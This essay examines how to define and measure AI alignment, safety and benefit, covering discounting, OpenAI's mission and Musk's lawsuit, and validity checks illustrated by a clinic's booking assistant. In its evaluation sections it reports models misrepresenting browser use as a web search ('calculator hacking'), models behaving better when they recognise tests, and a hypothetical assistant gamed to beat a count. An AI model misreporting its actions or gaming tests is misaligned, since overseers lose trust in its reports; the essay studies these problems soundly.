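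The same thing can happen to a whole society. Großmann calls it "performative target shift" and suggests that widespread use of AI could gradually make people more willing to let AI systems act on their own. If a survey in 2036 found that most people approved of this, that might be partly because the systems had changed what people approved of.

### How a discount rate reverses a ranking

Carroll and colleagues give every time step equal weight. Economists usually give later benefits less weight, dividing a benefit that arrives in t years by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate.

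Suppose the flattering answer gives Mia a benefit of 10 this year and nothing afterwards. An honest answer gives her nothing now, but it gives her a benefit of 15 ten years later, because it saves her relationship with her sister, who then looks after her during an illness.

| Discount rate | Flattering answer | Honest answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 15 ÷ 1.01¹⁰ = 13.6 | Honest |
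| 3% | 10 | 15 ÷ 1.03¹⁰ = 11.2 | Honest |
| 5% | 10 | 15 ÷ 1.05¹⁰ = 9.2 | Flattering |

The ranking reverses at an annual discount rate of about 4.1%, although nothing about Mia or the answers has changed. At 5%, a harm to 131 people 100 years from now counts about the same as a harm to one person today, while at 1% the equivalent is a harm to fewer than three people.

Some discounting is reasonable, because the sister might move abroad, and people in the future may be richer and need help less. But the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that it is wrong to give an enjoyment less weight merely because it comes later, and it is hard to see why a child's illness should matter less because she hasn't been born yet. A fixed cut-off is no more neutral than a discount rate, since a developer who measures benefit for 30 days gives full weight to the thirtieth day and none to the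 thirty-first. A very long period brings back the problem of judging systems by results that nobody could have foreseen.

### OpenAI's mission as a legal text

"Benefits all of humanity", the phrase in OpenAI's mission, specifies neither a measure of benefit nor a period. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to avoiding uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and allows it to consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve the same result. These are mostly limits on OpenAI's conduct, and a company could respect all of them without knowing whether Mia and Dan count as beneficiaries.

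In 2025 OpenAI restructured its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reports that a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and received a stake then worth $130 billion. The arrangement was meant to ensure that "the company's mission and commercial success advance together". They do in one respect, since the Foundation has more to give away if the company does well. But the company earns money when people choose its products, so its commercial success is closest to the first measure in the table, on which the flattering assistant and the feed both did well.

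The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities on the public's behalf, and both negotiated with OpenAI before letting its restructuring go ahead. Their conditions dealt mainly with control, charitable assets and safety. On safety and security, for example, the company's directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' returns. The officials thus treated the mission as a duty they could enforce through rules about who decides and on what grounds, but they didn't define what would count as a benefit to humanity. Members of the public have little power to enforce the mission themselves, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how a public benefit corporation balances profit and purpose.

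Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024 to enforce its mission. He accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, of betraying the charity and enriching themselves. He wanted more than $130 billion returned to the non-profit, both men removed and the restructuring undone (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that its mission hadn't changed and that a non-profit board was still in charge.

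The court dismissed Musk's claims without ruling on their merits. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury found that Musk had known of the conduct as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. Musk called this "a calendar technicality", as Associated Press' *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026) reports, and said he would appeal. A separate question, whether OpenAI and Microsoft broke competition law when raising money, remained open.

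The dismissal suggests that a private donor will find it difficult to enforce OpenAI's mission, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI kept to that mission or that nobody can enforce it. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes the judge as deeply hesitant to undo what public officials had negotiated, which would make the attorneys general the more likely enforcers. The dispute was about what OpenAI's founders had promised and who had profited. Even if Musk had sued in time, a court could have settled both questions without asking whether the company's products had made anyone better off.

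## How to turn a definition into a test

A clinic that is about to buy an AI product has to decide whether it leaves people better off, even though a court may never have to. Suppose the clinic is choosing between two versions of an assistant that books, moves and cancels appointments. The manager wants whichever is safer, more beneficial and better aligned, so she needs a way to measure all three.

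Political scientists have a similar problem with "democracy", which they can't measure until they decide what counts as one. In 2001, Robert Adcock and David Collier divided the work of defining and measuring such a concept into four levels. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach et al., 2025) adapted these levels to AI.

### From a word to a score

| Level | What it contains | "Aligned" at the clinic |
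|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the word | Obedient, honest, considerate, fair to all patients |
| Systematised concept | One explicit version, with its indicators | The assistant changes a booking only if the patient or the clinic's written rules call for it; the indicator is the number of other changes |
| Measurement instruments | The procedure for getting the numbers | Two receptionists compare the log of requests with the diary |
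| Measurements | The scores | 50 unrequested changes for version A, 10 for version B |

Wallach and colleagues work through the harder case of text that demeans social groups. They first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Then they look in the research literature for patterns that mark a text as demeaning, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, and the score is the total number of times the patterns occur. They decide who should do the counting only after these steps. Sociolinguists are good at spotting patterns, members of the groups know how it feels to be the target, and crowdworkers are cheap but need more training.

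They complain that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark for stereotypes, gives only a general definition of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. If two of them decided differently, the score would mix two concepts.

Asking people what they mean by a word doesn't always establish the background concept. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people believe they are using from the one that guides them in practice. Receptionists might say an assistant is "safe" if it harms no patients, but use the word only when complaining about double bookings. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would then ask which concept best serves the purpose. If the manager wants to protect patients, she should probably use the receptionists' stated definition and count double bookings separately.

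Saying what the word excludes can also help. Bean and colleagues recommend this where nobody agrees on a positive definition, and their example is that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning. At the clinic, a reminder that the patient signed up for isn't an unrequested action. Bean and colleagues also advise measuring the parts of a concept separately, because a single score for "aligned" could hide the fact that an assistant is obedient but dishonest.

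### What to fix before the test

The manager should write down four more things before anyone runs the test. Her target is the patient's request, within the clinic's written rules. The operating context is this clinic's website and phone line, with receptionists checking the diary every evening. The horizon is one year. Her threshold for "safe", the most harm she will accept, is 100 hours of patients' and staff's time lost.

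*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) offers a template that makes gaps easier to see: "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". People argue most about the concept, but the other blanks matter as much. Suppose a company wants to know how often its search engine produces stereotypes in ordinary use. If it tests the engine on prompts that people wrote to provoke stereotypes, it will greatly overestimate the rate, even with a perfect definition.

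The context includes the software around the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical medical systems built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. No test of the model alone could distinguish them. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims alignment to state whether the evidence comes from the model, its responses to fixed inputs, whole conversations, or the system in use.

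They also ran an experiment with three leading models, in which coders scored 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. One set of instructions, which told the model to help users check its answers, raised one model's score for this to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. So if the clinic's two versions use different models, a safeguard may work in only one of them, and the clinic has to test each version as installed. A draft framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology encourages this approach. It describes a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

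Medicine has long had researchers who choose their measure of success too late. In 2000 the American government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers can record a trial's main outcome in advance. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that researchers changed the main outcome of a significant proportion of registered trials after the listed start date. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, and such findings were rarer in later trials. Registration may be part of the reason, though newer treatments may also have had less room to improve on older ones.

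Some proposed standards for AI reports borrow the idea. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests for chemical and biological dangers, requires developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers whether the testers published their plan and the claims they hoped to support before they built the test. The clinic could do much the same by sending a page of definitions to a patients' group before the trial starts.

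### Checking the score against other evidence

The manager can follow all these steps and still measure the wrong thing. Her score should agree with other measures of the same property and differ from measures of other properties. Psychologists call these convergent and discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces both ideas to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

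To check for agreement, the clinic could phone a sample of patients and ask whether anyone had changed their bookings without being asked. This would be better than having another receptionist read the same log, because measures that share a method can agree for that reason alone. Desai and colleagues found an example among tests of bias. If the tests measured gender bias and racial bias, two different tests of gender bias should rank models more similarly than one test's questions about gender and its questions about race. Instead, the rankings depended more on which test the researchers used than on whether the questions were about gender or race.

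*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It tests 37 alignment behaviours in situations where behaving well has a downside, and finds that models that do well on one tend to do well on others. The paper suggests there may be a general alignment factor, comparable to general intelligence in people. But all 37 behaviours come from one benchmark, so its design may explain some of the correlation.

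A score can also track something other than what the test is meant to measure. DecodingTrust-Fair, another test of bias, gives a model a list of facts about a person, including race, gender and education, and asks whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. A model scores worse if its predictions differ between groups. Incomes differ between groups, so a model that knows more about real inequality may get a worse score. Desai and colleagues compared DecodingTrust-Fair's rankings of models with those from other benchmarks. Ignoring sign, its correlations with tests of knowledge were on average 0.14 stronger than those with other tests of bias. OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals, passed the same check. Anyone designing a new benchmark can repeat this check fairly easily, because Desai and colleagues have published their data on 53 models.

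At the clinic, version B may take fewer unrequested actions only because it understands patients better, so a lower count would be weak evidence that it respects limits. The manager could count unrequested actions only on requests that both versions understood correctly. Reading some of the raw material also helps. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), researchers read about 25 examples and 25 responses from each candidate benchmark before accepting it, partly to check that a model had misbehaved and not just misunderstood the task.

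### Whether the score predicts behaviour in use

The most demanding check of a test is whether it predicts what a system does after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a check of this kind at OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the older model's last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. A grader model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. After the release, they graded real conversations with the new model in the same way. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model came out.

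OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) looked across several releases at the kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, got only 7 right. The median error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5, which would mean predicting 15 cases, or about 7, when the true number was 10.

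The simulation was far less accurate for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator and presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. The results also didn't support their preregistered hypothesis that their forecasts would be better overall than assuming no change since the previous model. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

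The same graders also produced both the forecast and the result. If a grader regularly labeled politeness as deception, its forecasts could be perfect without measuring deception. Wallach and colleagues recommend predicting something outside the test. For the clinic, this might be how many patients turn up for appointments that no longer exist.

Wallach and colleagues describe four further checks:

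- **Face validity:** the test looks reasonable, for example to a receptionist.
- **Content validity:** it covers the important parts of the concept. The clinic's test would fail if "aligned" should include privacy, because nobody is counting messages sent to the wrong person.
- **Hypothesis validity:** the scores confirm what people already know, such as that bookings go wrong more often in holiday weeks.
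- **Consequential validity:** the test has acceptable effects. If the clinic penalised every unrequested action, the supplier might stop the assistant from warning patients that they had chosen the wrong doctor.

No fixed number of passes makes a test valid. Wallach and colleagues say only that the standard should be higher when more depends on the result, and that a test needs rechecking for each new context.

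### Naming what a study measured

Even a good test of unrequested bookings doesn't measure everything people mean by "aligned". Jha and colleagues, who think that the word covers three competing ideals, recommend qualified terms for what a study actually measured. Their example comes from researchers who worry about an AI takeover. These researchers have no superhuman system to study, so they often investigate the apparent preferences of existing models. Jha and colleagues would call the property in such a study "preference alignment". A system has it if

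- it possesses states that resemble preferences, and
- those preferences are desirable by some normative standard.

This makes it easier to see what people disagree about. One critic may doubt that a language model has preferences at all. Another may accept that it does but reject the standard. A third may accept the whole study but doubt that it helps to prevent a takeover. If the paper only calls the model "misaligned", they may not notice that their objections differ.

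Jha and colleagues want researchers who study social harm to be just as specific about its source. Some facial recognition software works badly on darker-skinned people because the training data included too few of them. A police force could also use accurate software to harm the same people. Better data would reduce the errors, but might make the police software more effective.

The proposal takes little effort to adopt, though "preference alignment" is an awkward example. Many AI researchers already use the phrase for training a model to give answers that people prefer, so a model could have preference alignment in that sense but not in the proposal's. The phrase also leaves "some normative standard" unspecified. A qualified term therefore works only if the definition comes with it. The clinic's manager might say that version B has better "booking-permission alignment, in the first year,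 at this clinic".

### Two versions of a booking assistant

Each version of the clinic's assistant receives 10,000 requests in a year, and every completed request saves half an hour. Version A completes 9,000 and takes 50 unrequested actions, each wasting an hour of someone's time. For instance, it might move an appointment by a day, so the patient has to phone to change it back. Version B completes 9,600 and takes 10 unrequested actions, but each wastes 20 hours. It might cancel a whole afternoon's appointments to make room for one.

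In the first year, A saves 9,000 × 0.5 − 50 × 1 = 4,450 hours, and B saves 9,600 × 0.5 − 10 × 20 = 4,600 hours.

The clinic has equal numbers of patients who book online and by phone. Under A, each group makes half the requests and gains 2,225 hours. B is so tiresome on the phone that many callers give up and queue at the front desk, so most of its 10,000 requests come from the website. It completes 7,200 online requests with no unrequested actions, which saves 3,600 hours. It completes 2,400 requests for callers, which saves 1,200 hours, but all ten of its unrequested actions affect callers and lose them 200 hours, so they gain only 1,000 hours overall.

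Finally, suppose that by the second year the receptionists trust B and no longer check the diary. They discover its mistakes later, so each one takes up 80 hours instead of 20. B's net benefit falls to 4,000 hours, while A's stays the same.

| Word and definition | Version A | Version B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned: completes requests | 9,000 | 9,600 | B |
| Aligned: rarely takes unrequested actions | 0.5% of requests | 0.1% of requests | B |
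| Safe: low expected harm in year one | 50 hours | 200 hours | A |
| Beneficial: net benefit in year one | 4,450 hours | 4,600 hours | B |
| Beneficial: net benefit to the worse-off group in year one | 2,225 hours | 1,000 hours | A |
| Beneficial: net benefit over two years | 8,900 hours | 8,600 hours | A |

A and B each win three times, and B is better aligned but less safe. Only A is safe under the manager's threshold of 100 hours, but both would be safe if she had chosen 250.

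Counting completed requests is easy because the software does it automatically, and it rewards an assistant for being useful. But it leaves out everything else the assistant does, and it gives a routine check-up the same weight as an urgent scan. It also misses the callers who gave up, because they made no request that B could fail.

The rate of unrequested actions comes closest to what OpenAI and METR call misalignment, and two people reading the same log will mostly agree on it. But it counts moving one appointment the same as cancelling an afternoon's appointments.

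Expected harm includes severity, so it ranks the two versions in the opposite order. But somebody has to express every harm in hours, even a missed diagnosis. The measure also omits benefits, so an assistant that refused every request would score better than both versions.

Net benefit corrects that omission by putting gains and losses on one scale, but it allows many small savings to outweigh a few people's serious losses. B's lead on net benefit is also thin, and it holds only if each unrequested action causes a loss of less than 35 hours. B would have the lower expected harm only if that loss were less than 5 hours. Between 5 and 35 hours, B therefore has the greater net benefit but also the greater expected harm.

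Chance matters too, because ten events are very few. A version that took ten unrequested actions this year might plausibly average anywhere from about 5 to 18 a year. At 18, B's net benefit would be 4,440 hours, slightly less than A's, so B's lead could be luck. We can be more confident that B does more harm, since even five actions would lose 100 hours, twice A's 50.

Judging by the worse-off group protects the callers, whose results are hidden in the total. But the clinic would then have to prefer A no matter how much more time B saved patients who book online. It would also need to record which group each patient belongs to, and dividing patients differently, such as by age or language, might change the answer.

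Only the two-year measure includes the receptionists' growing trust in B. It would favour B again if B's second-year benefit were above 4,300 hours. But the manager has to choose now, so she must either rely on a forecast or buy one version and wait. If she waits, the supplier will probably have replaced both versions before she has the answer.

### Optimising against the test

A common objection to a fixed definition is that people will work towards the test instead of the property, as Goodhart's law predicts. Suppose the supplier learns that the clinic counts unrequested changes to the diary. It could release a version C that leaves the diary alone and sends patients text messages urging them to cancel. The count would fall to zero, but patients would keep losing appointments.

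Following the four levels, the clinic can keep its explicit definition and replace the indicator, for example by counting messages as well as changes to the diary, and then retest the older versions. It should also keep comparing the count with something the supplier can't easily influence, such as how many patients arrive for appointments that no longer exist. If the count falls but the number of these patients doesn't, the test has probably stopped working.

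Fresh material from real use is also harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions. Models may recognise a test and behave better during it, but OpenAI found little sign that models could tell its simulated conversations from real ones. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests. Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can run a similar simulation on public ones. When OpenAI did this, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

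Testers can cheat as well, by trying different settings until they get the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to a plan before the model under test exists. On March 25, 2026, the researchers registered their data, their thresholds and 11 ways of configuring a model. They then ran the plan on six models released later, starting with Grok 4.20, so they couldn't have adjusted the settings to suit those models. But a developer who reads a public plan could still train the next model to do well on it. Testers should therefore publish the definition and the scoring rules but keep the test questions private, even though outsiders then can't check the questions.

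### The political choice inside a definition

A precise definition can also make a political decision look like a technical one. If the supplier reports that B is "3.4% more beneficial", few readers will guess that this means net hours in the first year, added up over all patients, or that somebody decided online patients' gains could offset callers' losses.

This does happen, but leaving "beneficial" undefined wouldn't prevent it. The supplier would still have to count something, and the choice would be hidden in its software. Wallach and colleagues argue similarly for separating the definition from the instrument, because people who couldn't follow an argument about scoring software can still say which groups and harms a definition should cover. In their example, people with disabilities who read the definition might point out that its list of demeaning patterns omits calling them "inspirational".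 They would be unlikely to find that omission by reading code.

Writing the definition down doesn't ensure that anybody listens to the patients. The supplier could also calculate all six measures in the table, see that B wins on three, and publish only those. The clinic can prevent this by choosing its measure before the trial, but then whoever chooses the measure has most of the power. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't help people decide what to measure or which decisions the results should inform. The patients' group that receives the manager's page of definitions should therefore include some people who book by phone and have time to object before the trial starts.
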